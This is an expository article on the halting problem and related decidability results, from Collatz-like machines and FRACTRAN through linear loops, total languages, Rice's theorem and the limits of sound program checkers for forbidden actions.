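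Michel gives four small Turing machines that stop on every positive integer exactly when the conjecture is true. One has five states and four symbols, which makes it smaller than any known universal machine with the same number of states or the same number of symbols. It writes numbers in base 3, where multiplying by 3 is easy. It divides the number by 2 from left to right, as in long division, and uses its state to record whether the remainder is 0 or 1. If the final remainder is 1, it writes a 2 at the right-hand end.

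This gives the right result because an odd number has the form 2m + 1. Dividing it by 2 gives m with remainder 1, and appending the digit 2 in base 3 turns m into 3m + 2, which equals (3(2m + 1) + 1)/2. For example, 7 is 21 in base 3. The machine replaces the 2 with 1 and the 1 with 0, leaving a remainder of 1. It then appends a 2, which gives 102, or 11 in decimal.

According to *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (2013), some even smaller machines, found in busy beaver searches, behave in a Collatz-like way, so whether they halt on general inputs is an open problem in number theory. The paper lists such machines with two states and four symbols, three states and three symbols, and five states and two symbols. Nobody has proved that halting is undecidable for these machines, but a proof that it is decidable would have to deal with Collatz-like problems.

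### Conway's undecidable version

In 1972 John Conway proved that a generalisation of the Collatz problem is undecidable. He later turned the method into a programming language, FRACTRAN, in which a program is a list of fractions. Starting from a positive integer n, we multiply n by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number, then repeat with the result. The program stops when no fraction gives a whole number.

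The program with the single fraction 3/2 performs addition. Starting from 12, which is 2² × 3¹, it computes 18 and then 27, which is 3³, and stops. Each step removes one factor of 2 and adds one factor of 3, so the program adds the exponents 2 and 1. The exponent of each prime can serve as a register holding a whole number. A fraction whose denominator is divisible by 2 applies only if the exponent of 2 is not zero, so the program can test whether a register holds zero. Exponents of other primes can keep track of which instruction comes next. This is enough to imitate any Turing machine.

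The connection with Collatz is that the choice of fraction depends only on the remainder when we divide n by some fixed number N. The Collatz rule similarly depends on whether n is odd or even. Conway's functions have the form

f(n) = bₙ × n

where the multipliers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on are fractions that repeat with period N. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Syracuse problem* explains, Conway defined one particular function of this kind for which the set of starting numbers that eventually lead to a power of 2 is semi-decidable but not decidable. The function is fixed, and only the starting number varies, so this is a fixed-program halting problem. We can write a program that applies f repeatedly and stops at the first power of 2.

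Conway's *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* describes an explicit game with 24 linear functions that never stops from certain numbers, although nobody can prove this. More generally, suppose a computer can check the proofs of a fixed system of axioms, and the system proves only true statements about halting. Then any program with an undecidable halting problem has inputs on which it runs forever but the system cannot prove that it does. If the system could prove every such case, a procedure could decide whether the program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never halts, since one of the two would always give an answer.

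We can also let the function vary and ask about all starting numbers at once. *Undecidable problems* (2012) calls this version the generalised Collatz problem. The input is a function that multiplies n by one constant and adds another, both depending on the remainder of n, and the question is whether every positive integer eventually leads to 1. Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon proved in 2007 that this problem is as hard as totality.

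These results do not settle the original problem, which concerns one particular function. *The 3x+1 Problem* notes that the known proofs encode a universal computer and do not apply to the 3x+1 function, but that the function might still encode an undecidable problem in some other way.

### One program and one input

When both the program and the input are fixed, the halting problem is decidable, because either the program that always outputs "stops" or the one that always outputs "does not stop" answers correctly. Three program-input pairs have eight possible tables of answers, and a program that contains the correct table decides all three. The same holds for any finite list, even one that includes pairs whose behaviour standard set theory cannot settle.

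We do not need to know which table is right, because a problem is decidable if a correct procedure exists, whether or not anyone can identify it. The argument relies on the law of excluded middle, by which each program either stops or does not. Constructive mathematicians, who do not assume this law, would not call the problem decidable until they had a procedure and a proof that it was correct.

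There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of answers for a list of 1,000 program-input pairs, but we only need to know how many of the pairs halt. If 600 do, we can run all 1,000 in parallel until 600 have halted, and then we know that the other 400 never will. The count can be any number from 0 to 1,000, so one of 1,001 short procedures is correct, although we may not know which.

A problem with infinitely many cases can also be decidable even if no one knows which procedure decides it. Consider a program that, on input n, searches the decimal digits of π for n consecutive 7s and stops if it finds them. If π contains arbitrarily long runs of 7s, the program stops on every n. Otherwise there is a longest run, of length m, and the program stops exactly when n is at most m. Its halting problem is decidable in both cases, but we would need to know whether there is a longest run and, if so, how long it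 is to choose the right procedure.

The full halting problem differs because one procedure has to work for every pair of program and input. If we list all pairs in order, then for each k there is a table of correct answers for the first k pairs. No single program can produce that table from k for every k, because such a program would decide H.

### Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

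The search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is a program with no input, so it gives a single halting question. It can be written in Python as follows:

```python
def is_prime(k):
    return k > 1 and all(k % d != 0 for d in range(2, k))

n = 4
while any(is_prime(p) and is_prime(n - p) for p in range(2, n)):
    n = n + 2
```

The loop passes 100, for example, because 100 = 3 + 97. By 2013 Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample, so if the program stops, it stops beyond that point. Whether it stops is decidable even if no one ever proves the conjecture, because the question has a single answer. The question of whether the Collatz program is total is decidable for the same reason.

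We can write a similar program for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely connected with the distribution of primes. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A program cannot finish checking all the zeros, because there are infinitely many.

A search for a counterexample can use whole numbers instead. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when every positive integer n satisfies

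σ(n) ≤ hₙ + e^(hₙ) × ln(hₙ)

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.32.

In round k, the program tests the inequality for every n up to k, calculating the right side to k decimal places. It stops if some σ(n) exceeds the right side by more than the possible rounding error. If the hypothesis were false, some n would violate the inequality, and the program would stop once k had reached n and the calculation was precise enough. If the hypothesis is true, the program runs forever.

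The program is now known to run forever. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisting of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

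The halting question for this program was decidable even before the proof, by the procedure that always outputs "does not stop". The proof showed that this procedure is correct, which no one could have learned by running the program for any length of time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through the entire exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

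## Kinds of program whose halting can be decided, and the cost of time and memory limits

Some restrictions on programs make halting decidable. In some languages every program stops, so the answer is always yes. For other kinds of program, a decision procedure exists but is hard to find, and one of those described below took mathematicians fifteen years. Limits on time or memory also make halting decidable, but finding the answer can take too long to be useful.

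### Loops with a count set in advance

In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a language, now known as LOOP, whose programs cannot repeat anything without first fixing the number of repetitions. The programs work on registers that hold non-negative integers of any size. They can copy one register to another, add 1 to a register, set a register to 0, and repeat a block of instructions. This program doubles the number in X:

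```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

The computer reads X once, when the loop begins, and repeats the block that many times. If X is 5, the block runs five times and leaves X at 10. If the computer checked X again before each repetition, the program would never stop.

Every LOOP program stops. A program without loops carries out each instruction once and then stops. If a block always stops, then repeating it a fixed number of times also ends, and the same reasoning applies to nested loops. A procedure that always outputs "stops" therefore decides halting for this language.

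LOOP programs can add, multiply, raise to powers and find the nth prime. Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These programs cannot search without a limit. For example, a LOOP program can test Goldbach's conjecture for all even numbers up to n, but it cannot keep going until it finds a counterexample.

LOOP programs also cannot compute functions that grow too fast. Meyer and Ritchie defined a series of functions in which f₁(x) is 2x, f₂(x) is 2ˣ, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, so f₃(4) is 65,536. We calculate each later function at x by applying the previous one x times, starting from 1. The number of steps in a program with k instructions and loops nested n deep is at most the result of applying fₙ k times to its largest input. For large enough inputs, fₙ₊₁ exceeds any fixed number of applications of fₙ, so the function that takes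 x to fₓ(x) eventually exceeds the running time of every LOOP program. Since each instruction raises the largest number in the registers by at most 1, no LOOP program can compute this function, although a program in an ordinary language can.

A guarantee that a program stops is of little practical use if the bound on its running time is enormous. Meyer and Ritchie write that if no function smaller than f₇ bounds the running time, "the program might just as well contain an infinite loop".

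Other questions about LOOP programs remain undecidable, because a LOOP program can run any Turing machine for a given number of steps. For any Turing machine e and input x, we can write a LOOP program that, on input t, runs e on x for t steps and begins a very long count if e has stopped by then. The long count happens on some input exactly when e stops on x. Meyer and Ritchie proved that, for this reason, no procedure can always decide whether a program with loops nested three or more deep runs faster than expected from its nesting depth.

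### Machines with finite memory

If a machine has a fixed amount of memory and its whole configuration fits in m bits, it has at most 2ᵐ configurations. A machine that is still running after 2ᵐ steps has therefore repeated one and will never stop, so we can decide whether it halts by running it for 2ᵐ steps.

Suppose a machine with three bits of memory stores a number from 0 to 7, starts at 1 and stops when it reaches 0. If it adds 3 at each step and subtracts 8 whenever the result exceeds 7, it goes through 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and 0, and stops. If it adds 2 instead, it goes through 1, 3, 5 and 7 and returns to 1, so it never stops.

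We can detect a repetition without storing all the earlier configurations by running two copies of the machine, one twice as fast as the other. If the machine loops, the faster copy eventually meets the slower one in the same configuration.

The method also works when the amount of memory depends on the input. A Turing machine with q states and k symbols that uses only the n squares of its input has at most q × n × kⁿ configurations. For ten states, two symbols and 20 squares, the maximum is about 210 million.

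A machine with fixed memory cannot count past a fixed number, so it cannot decide, for inputs of every length, whether the input contains as many 0s as 1s.

### Linear loops

The variables of a linear loop can grow without limit, so the loop can run forever without repeating a configuration. Such a loop has the form

while Bx > b do x := Ax + c

where x is a list of variables, A and B are matrices of constants, and b and c are lists of constants. The condition consists of linear inequalities. Each pass replaces every variable with a linear combination of the old values plus a constant, and the body contains no "if". The question is whether the loop stops for every choice of starting values.

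The answer can depend on which numbers we allow. Braverman, in *Termination of Integer Linear Programs*, gives this example:

```python
while 4*x + y > 0:
    x, y = -2*x + 4*y, 4*x
```

The loop stops after five passes from x = 1, y = 1 and after ten from x = 3, y = 4. It stops for all integers but not for all real numbers. It runs forever if x and y are both positive and x/y = (√17 − 1)/4, because each pass then multiplies both variables by √17 − 1, or about 3.12. No integers have this ratio, because √17 is irrational. From any other starting point, (x, y) has a component in a second direction, which each pass multiplies by about −5.12. This component grows faster than the rest and changes sign on every pass, so it eventually makes 4x + y negative.

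The multipliers 3.12 and −5.12 are the eigenvalues of the matrix A. In 2004 Ashish Tiwari used eigenvalues to prove that it is decidable whether a linear loop terminates over the real numbers, and conjectured that the same is true over the integers. Braverman proved decidability for the rational numbers in 2006, and for the integers when b and c are zero. The integer case is harder because a loop can run forever from an integer point near a line that contains none. In another of Braverman's examples, the condition is 4x − 5y > 0 and each pass replaces x with 2x + 4y and y with 4x. The only line on which each pass multiplies both variables by a positive number contains no integer point except (0, 0). But the loop runs forever from (9, 7), because the ratio of x to y approaches the ratio on that line, which satisfies the condition.

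Hosseini, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019), in *Termination of Linear Loops over the Integers*, confirmed Tiwari's conjecture. They write the quantity that the loop condition tests after n passes as a sum of terms that grow like powers of the eigenvalues, and look at the fastest-growing terms. If these stay above some positive bound after scaling, the condition holds from some pass onwards. If they repeatedly fall below some negative bound, the loop stops. The difficult starting points are those where the scaled terms come arbitrarily close to zero without falling below it by any fixed amount. Hosseini and colleagues avoid having to settle these by proving that if such a point exists, suitable averages of the values the loop later reaches from it are starting points from which the condition eventually holds forever. It then remains to determine whether a certain set contains an integer point,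 which is decidable.

It is not known whether we can decide if a linear loop halts from one given starting point. For programs in general, it is harder to decide whether a program halts on all inputs than on one. For linear loops, however, the question about all inputs gives a decision procedure more freedom, because it can look for any starting point from which the loop runs forever. The one-input question can't be reduced to the all-inputs question by storing the input in the program, because a linear loop has no separate instruction to set its starting values.

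The open question is equivalent to the Positivity Problem, which asks whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous d terms, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The Skolem Problem asks whether such a sequence ever reaches zero, and corresponds to a loop with the condition x ≠ 0. It is no harder than the Positivity Problem, because a sequence of integers uₙ avoids zero exactly when uₙ² − 1 is never negative. According to *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026), the Skolem Problem has been proved decidable only for d up to 4, and the Positivity Problem only for d up to 5. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* still described the Skolem Problem as open in November 2026.

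A talk by Bilu, Luca and colleagues (2022) used the following loop to show how simple a program can be before its halting stops being obvious:

```python
x, y, z = 1, 0, 0
while x != 0:
    x, y, z = 2*x + y, y + 3 - z, 6 - 4*z
```

The values of x begin 1, 2, 7, 14, 49, 44, 343, −286, 3373. After n passes,

xₙ = 3 × 2ⁿ + (−4)ⁿ/25 − 9n/5 − 51/25

From n = 7 onwards, the term (−4)ⁿ/25 is larger in absolute value than the other terms combined, so x is never zero and the loop runs forever. This argument does not work in the unsolved cases, where several of the largest terms grow at the same rate and can nearly cancel.

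Even where termination is decidable, it can take a long time to decide. The loop "while Bx > b do x := x" never changes its variables, so it stops for all integer inputs exactly when no integers satisfy Bx > b. Checking whether any integers satisfy it is integer programming, which is NP-hard. *On Termination of Integer Linear Loops* (2014) concludes that termination over the integers is coNP-hard.

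Xia and Zhang (2009) proved in *Termination of Linear Programs with Nonlinear Constraints* that termination over the integers is undecidable if the loop conditions can contain polynomials. For a polynomial D with integer coefficients, the loop "while 1 − D(x)² > 0 do x := x" runs forever from a list of integers x exactly when D(x) = 0. Deciding whether the loop halts on every integer input would therefore decide whether D has an integer root, which is Hilbert's tenth problem and is undecidable.

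### Two counters

Undecidability also returns if a linear loop can choose between several linear updates. Braverman notes that such loops can simulate counter machines, whose memory consists of a few non-negative integers. A counter machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and jump to a different instruction if a counter is zero. The loop needs one variable for each counter and one for the number of the current instruction, which determines the next update.

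In the 1960s Marvin Minsky proved that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. The construction has three parts:

1. Split the tape at the head and treat the symbols on each side as the digits of a number. To move the head, multiply one number by the base and add a digit, and divide the other by the base. A machine with three counters a, b and c can do this, using c as working space.
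2. Store all three counters in the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, as in Conway's FRACTRAN. To add 1 to a, double this number. To subtract 1 from a, halve it. The counter a is zero when the number is odd.
3. Use a second counter for the arithmetic. To double the first counter, repeatedly subtract 1 from it and add 2 to the second until the first is zero, then move the result back. To halve it, subtract 2 and add 1 instead. If a remainder of 1 is left, the number was odd, and the machine can restore it.

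For example, if a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, the first counter holds 12. Adding 1 to a changes it to 24.

The halting problem for two-counter machines is undecidable even when both counters start at zero, because a machine can first build any starting number by repeatedly adding 1.

Halting is decidable for machines with only one counter. While the counter is positive, each instruction determines the next, so an instruction soon recurs. If the counter has not fallen in the meantime, the machine repeats the same instructions forever. If it has fallen, it keeps falling until it reaches zero or the machine stops. When the counter is zero, the configuration is just the current instruction, so if the counter keeps returning to zero, a configuration eventually repeats and the machine runs forever.

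A LOOP program can easily do arithmetic on two counters. A counter machine is harder to analyse because it can repeat instructions until a counter reaches zero, and those instructions can increase that counter.

### Languages in which every program stops

LOOP was a language for studying computation, but some practical languages also guarantee that every program stops. Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) proposed a style of programming "in which all computations terminate", and his *Total Functional Programming* (2004) developed it. Rocq and Agda, which people use to write both mathematical proofs and programs, work in a similar way.

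These languages usually allow a function to call itself only on a smaller part of its input. For example, a function that adds up a list can call itself on the list without its first element. The list is finite, so the calls eventually end. The Collatz program does not follow this rule, because (3n + 1)/2 is larger than n. To write it in Rocq or Agda as a function that runs until it reaches 1, a programmer would have to prove that it always reaches 1, which is the Collatz conjecture.

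One reason for the restriction is that we can't safely reason about functions as ordinary mathematics if programs may run forever. *Total functional programming* (Seo, 2015), summarizing Turner's work, gives the example of a function defined by loop n = 1 + loop n. If loop 0 were a number, we could subtract it from both sides of loop 0 = 1 + loop 0 and conclude that 0 = 1.

A web server is supposed to run indefinitely, so a language in which every program must halt needs another way to describe it. Turner distinguished data, which is finite, from codata, which can be infinite. A program can produce an endless stream of codata as long as it computes each successive piece in finite time.

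Total languages can be much more expressive than LOOP. In Agda, for example, a programmer can define the function that takes x to fₓ(x). But no such language contains every total program. Suppose that every program in a language takes a number and returns a number, and that each program has a code number. An interpreter for the language is a function eval such that eval(p, x) is the output of program p on input x. If the language contained its own interpreter, we could derive a contradiction:

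1. Define evil(n) = eval(n, n) + 1. This is also a program in the language, so it has a code number k.
2. Since eval runs programs correctly, eval(k, k) = evil(k).
3. By the definition of evil, evil(k) = eval(k, k) + 1 = evil(k) + 1.

No number equals itself plus 1, so the language does not contain eval. But eval is total, because every program it runs stops, and we can write it in Python. Conor McBride used this argument in *on termination*, a message to a Haskell mailing list, to show that any total language leaves out some total programs. Python can contain its own interpreter without contradiction because in Python evil runs forever on its own code number.

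Programmers long took the argument to mean that a total language, one in which every program stops, cannot have an interpreter written in itself. In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016), Brown and Palsberg constructed one for the total language F-omega. F-omega gives each program a type, which specifies what the program takes as input and returns. In their interpreter, the type of a program's code depends on the type of the program. The code of a function on numbers is not itself a number, so the function cannot take its own code as input, and the definition of evil is not a valid program.

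Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) showed that Brown and Palsberg's definition of an interpreter is so permissive that almost any total language that can represent numbers and pairs has one. Bauer built one for System T, a much simpler language than F-omega, but admitted that he had "abused the definition" and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has structural properties that his lacks. The diagonal argument still holds if programs are coded as plain numbers or texts, as they are for an ordinary interpreter, so F-omega also cannot express some total programs.

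### Stopping within a given number of steps

We can always decide whether a program halts within t steps by running it for t steps. Many systems impose such a limit, and some blockchains do so by charging a fee for every step.

How hard it is to decide whether a program halts within t steps depends on how we write t, because complexity theorists measure running time relative to the length of the input. In unary notation, t is a row of t marks, so a limit of one million steps makes the input at least a million symbols long. We can then run the program for t steps in time polynomial in the length of the input, so the problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. It is also P-complete, which means that every problem in P reduces to it by a simple translation.

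When the time limit t is written in binary, a limit of one million takes only 20 digits. Ten more digits multiply the limit by 1,024, so the time needed to run the program for t steps grows exponentially with the length of t. Deciding whether a program halts within t steps is then complete for exponential time. Suppose some program solves a problem in at most 2ⁿ steps on inputs of length n. We can rewrite it to stop if the answer is yes and loop forever if the answer is no. The answer for an input x is then yes exactly when the rewritten program stops on x within about 2ⁿ steps, and we can write that limit with about n digits. The same argument works for 2 raised to any polynomial in n, so a fast procedure for time-bounded halting would give fast procedures for all problems solvable in exponential time.

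### Why no checker can always beat the time limit

A diagonal argument shows that no checker can quickly and correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop within a time limit. A checker might still predict this for some programs by reading their text, without running them.

Let D be a checker that always correctly decides whether a program p stops within t steps. For each t, build a program dₜ that contains D and does the following:

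1. It runs D on its own text and the number t.
2. If the verdict is "stops within t steps", it loops forever.
3. If the verdict is "does not stop within t steps", it stops at once.

Suppose that t is 1,000,000 and that dₜ needs ten steps to carry out each step of D. If D reached its verdict in 1,000 steps, dₜ would have the verdict after about 10,000 steps and would have plenty of time to make it false. To be right about dₜ, D must take at least about 100,000 steps. In general, if dₜ needs c steps for each step of D and c₀ steps for everything else, then

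c × (running time of D on dₜ) + c₀ ≥ t

A correct D can still exist, but it takes so long to run that dₜ cannot stop within t steps. D answers "does not stop within t steps", and dₜ stops once it has this answer, after more than t steps.

The text of dₜ is a fixed program and the number t, so its length is about log₂ t plus a constant. The running time of D is therefore exponential in the length of its input, and no always-correct checker runs in polynomial time when t is written in binary.

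In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a similar argument to prove that programs can solve more problems if they have enough extra time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the argument to checkers that decide whether a program will perform a forbidden action within T steps. The program built from the checker performs the action if the checker permits it and does nothing otherwise. The resulting "budget theorem" is essentially the inequality above.

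Pérez-Acle also ran this construction against eight checkers, with eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole budget of T steps was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the budget, one that searched the text for the forbidden instruction, and one that permitted everything. Against the half-budget checker, the program performed the action at step T/2 + 3, still within the limit.

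Therefore, an always-correct check before a program runs cannot, in the worst case, be much faster than running the program in isolation for the full time limit. The theorem does not cover average cases, and a checker can be faster if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided.

### The objection that real computers are finite

Every real computer has a finite memory, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. However, the decision procedure may have to run for as many steps as the machine has configurations, so finite memory does not by itself make the undecidability theorem irrelevant in practice, as some people conclude it does. The table shows how long the procedure takes at a billion steps per second.

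| Bits of memory | Configurations | Time to go through all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 4 seconds |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |
| 128 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | about 10^301,013 years |

The objection is correct for a controller with 16 bits of memory, because we can examine every configuration. But even 125 kilobytes of memory holds a million bits. The number of configurations of a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 41 billion digits, so we can't examine them all.

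In a 1967 textbook, Minsky doubted that arguments based only on a machine being finite have much significance. He gave the example of a machine with a million two-state parts. Even if it ran at the frequency of cosmic rays, he wrote, "the aeons of galactic evolution would be as nothing" compared with the time it could take to complete one cycle.

Pérez-Acle gives a finite-memory version of the diagonal argument for forbidden actions, and it also works for halting. Suppose a checker D correctly decides halting for every program that needs at most m bits of memory. Let d be a program that runs D on d's own text, then loops forever if D's verdict is that d halts, and halts otherwise. This takes only slightly more memory than D. If d fitted into m bits, D's verdict on it would have to be correct, but d's behavior makes that verdict wrong. D must therefore use almost m bits or more. So a computer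 cannot decide halting for all the programs that fit in its own memory, unless those programs have slightly less memory available than the checker.

This argument gives a lower bound only on memory. Pérez-Acle derives a lower bound on time of about 2ᵐ steps, but it applies to checkers that must be right about all programs with a time limit of 2ᵐ steps, including programs that use more than m bits. For programs confined to m bits, halting is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A proof that it cannot be solved in polynomial time would show that P and PSPACE are different, which is an open question.

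A repeated configuration proves that a run is endless only if nothing outside the machine can change what happens next. Minsky's statement that a finite machine must eventually repeat itself applies to one "left completely to itself". A server that returns to the same configuration after each request may still stop when it receives a different request. To decide whether it ever stops, we would need to know which requests it will receive.

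## What undecidability allows a program checker to guarantee

People who check programs usually want to know more than whether a program stops, such as whether it sorts lists correctly or ever deletes a certain file. No procedure can answer such questions for every program. A checker can still guarantee that every program it approves has the desired property, provided it is allowed to leave some programs with that property unapproved.

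### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. It is a property of the function if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Two programs compute the same function if, on each input, either both stop with the same output or neither stops.

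Take the property of computing squares, and suppose that a checker S could decide it. For any pair (e, x), we can build a program t that does the following on input n:

1. It runs e on x.
2. It returns n².

No program can decide, for every program, whether it computes squares. If such a program S existed, we could take any program e and input x and write a program t that first runs e on x, then returns the square of t's own input. If e stops on x, t computes squares. If e runs forever on x, t returns nothing. We could therefore use S's answer for t to determine whether e stops on x, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that.

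The general proof replaces squaring with any program that has the property. Let z be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that z lacks the property. Some program b has it, because the property is non-trivial. Let t be the program that, on input n, runs e on x and then runs b on n. If e stops on x, t computes the same function as b and has the property. Otherwise t computes the same function as z and lacks it. Deciding whether t has the property would therefore decide whether e stops on x. If z has the property, the same argument shows that the opposite property is undecidable, and so the original is too, because a procedure for deciding either would also decide the other.

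The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A checker can easily decide whether a program contains the word "while", and two programs that compute the same function can differ in whether they contain it. Type checkers also work on the text, deciding whether it follows certain rules. Programs that follow the rules cannot make certain errors. Many type checkers reject any program that contains an instruction to add a number to a word, even in a branch that the program never reaches.

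Rice's theorem also does not cover how a program arrives at its output. For example, it is decidable whether a program stops on input 0 within 100 steps, although some programs do and others don't. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that breaking out of an isolated environment is also a property of a program's run, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly. They use the same method to prove that breaking out is undecidable, with a program that first runs e and then behaves like some program Q that breaks out. The proof assumes that running e does not itself count as a violation and does not prevent the later violation by Q. A rule that forbids an action only during the first 100 steps fails the second assumption, because running e could delay Q until the rule no longer applied.

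The theorem is also about all programs, so it does not rule out proving that a particular program computes squares. Restricting the programs sometimes makes a property decidable, but not always. Every LOOP program stops, for example, but no procedure can decide which LOOP programs return 0 on every input. For any program e and input x, we can write a LOOP program that takes a number n, runs e on x for n steps, and returns 1 if e has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program returns 0 on every input exactly when e never stops on x, so a procedure that could decide this would also solve the halting problem.

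### What a finite record can establish

Even when a property is undecidable, a procedure may be able to confirm every program that has it, or every program that lacks it. Pérez-Acle examined this for three rules about programs that can perform a forbidden action, publish values and return an answer.

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every compliant program? |
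|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same values whichever of two secrets the program receives | no | no |
| Return an answer on every input | no | no |

Pérez-Acle describes confirmation using certificates, which are finite pieces of evidence that a fixed procedure can check in finite time. A set of programs is semi-decidable exactly when all the programs in it, and no others, can have certificates. If they do, a procedure can confirm that a program is in the set by trying all possible certificates in turn. Conversely, if a procedure confirms every program in the set, the number of steps it takes on each program can serve as that program's certificate.

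Suppose the forbidden action is deleting a file. If a program deletes the file at step 5,000, that step number is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program for that long and see the deletion. Safe programs have no such certificate in general. For any pair (e, x), we can build a program that runs e on x and deletes the file if that run stops. This program is safe exactly when e runs forever on x, so a procedure that could confirm the safety of every safe program could also confirm every case of running forever, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this reduction from a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues.

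Under the confidentiality rule, a program receives a secret, 0 or 1, and must publish the same values in both cases. The observer sees the values and their order, but not when they appear, and cannot tell whether a program that is publishing nothing has stopped. If a program publishes its secret, two short runs are enough to prove the leak. But a program can also leak its secret by publishing nothing. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs e on x, and publishes 0 only if that run stops. This program leaks the secret exactly when e runs forever on x, so no procedure can confirm every leak. No procedure can confirm every case of compliance either, because a program that runs e on x and then publishes its secret is compliant exactly when e runs forever on x.

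The rule that a program must always answer is essentially totality. No procedure can confirm every total program, and none can confirm every program that is not total. The confidentiality rule is equally hard. For any program p, we can build a program that publishes 0 forever if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs p on input 0, then input 1 and so on, publishing a 0 after each answer. It publishes the same endless sequence in both cases exactly when p answers every input. A device for H would therefore decide which programs are safe, but not which follow the other two rules.

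Pérez-Acle also showed that a procedure can confirm every program in a category of visible behaviour exactly when it is possible to list finite records of behaviour such that a program belongs to the category if and only if it produces one of them. For programs that delete the file on input 0, each record is a finite series of events that includes the deletion. Confirmation can be impossible because later behaviour may take a program out of the category, as when a program that has done nothing so far deletes the file. It can also be impossible because no finite record is enough, as when a program has answered a million inputs but may still fail on the next.

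For every non-trivial rule about visible behaviour, no procedure can confirm every program on the side that contains the silent program, which runs forever without doing anything visible. The proof reuses the construction from Rice's theorem, with the silent program as z. A program that silently runs e on x, and then behaves like some program from the other side, looks like z exactly when e runs forever. Confirming that this program is on z's side would therefore confirm that e runs forever on x, which no procedure can do in every case.

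Pérez-Acle advises people who need checkable rules to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A checker can confirm this from a finite run, and nothing the program does later can change the result. But such a rule cannot replace a prohibition, because a program that has published the statement may still do something forbidden, such as deleting a file.

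### Good programs that a sound checker misses

A sound checker never approves a bad program. Even a checker that approves nothing is sound, so a sound checker's usefulness depends on how many good programs it can approve. It may reject the other good programs, abstain on them or run forever.

When no procedure can confirm every good program, a sound checker must miss infinitely many good programs. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of the missed programs to the checker, which would then confirm every good program.

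From the text of a sound checker C, we can write a particular good program that it misses. Let q be the following program:

1. It runs C on q's own text.
2. If C approves, it deletes the file. Otherwise it stops.

If C approved q, then q would delete the file, and C would have approved a bad program. C is sound, so it does not approve q. Then q never deletes the file, which makes it a good program that C does not approve. This holds even if C runs forever on q, because q then never gets past its first step. The program g in the diagonal proof made its candidate give a wrong answer, but q does not make C wrong, because C does not have to approve every good program.

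The text of q is the text of C plus a fixed number of characters, so a sound checker of n bits fails to approve a good program of n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers. One checker approved only programs whose text did not contain the forbidden instruction, and another approved only programs that stopped within 1,000 steps without performing it. No checker approved the program built from it, and none of these programs performed the forbidden action within 100,000 steps. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long and the additional text was 938 to 949 characters, so q is about as long as the checker only when the checker is much longer than these four.

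A similar construction works for the rule that a program must always answer, but Pérez-Acle's version needs a correction. The program searches for a certificate that it is good, loops forever if it finds one, and returns 0 otherwise. If the search has no limit, the program never returns 0. Limiting the search to the first n certificates on input n fixes this. If any certificate were valid, the program would loop on all large enough inputs, and the checker would have approved a bad program. So no certificate is valid, and the program answers every input.

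A sound checker may also fail to approve safe programs that contain no copy of it. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If a checker approved this program, nobody could know the checker was sound without knowing that the conjecture is true.

### What a checker can still guarantee

In practice a checker rarely has to approve every good program. Let P be the set of good programs, and let O be the programs that the checker must approve, all of which are good. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always gives a verdict can approve everything in O and nothing outside P exactly when there is a decidable set A with

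O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The result follows almost directly from the definitions. The programs that the checker approves form such a set A, and any procedure that decides such a set can serve as the checker. If the checker may run forever instead of rejecting a program, A only has to be semi-decidable.

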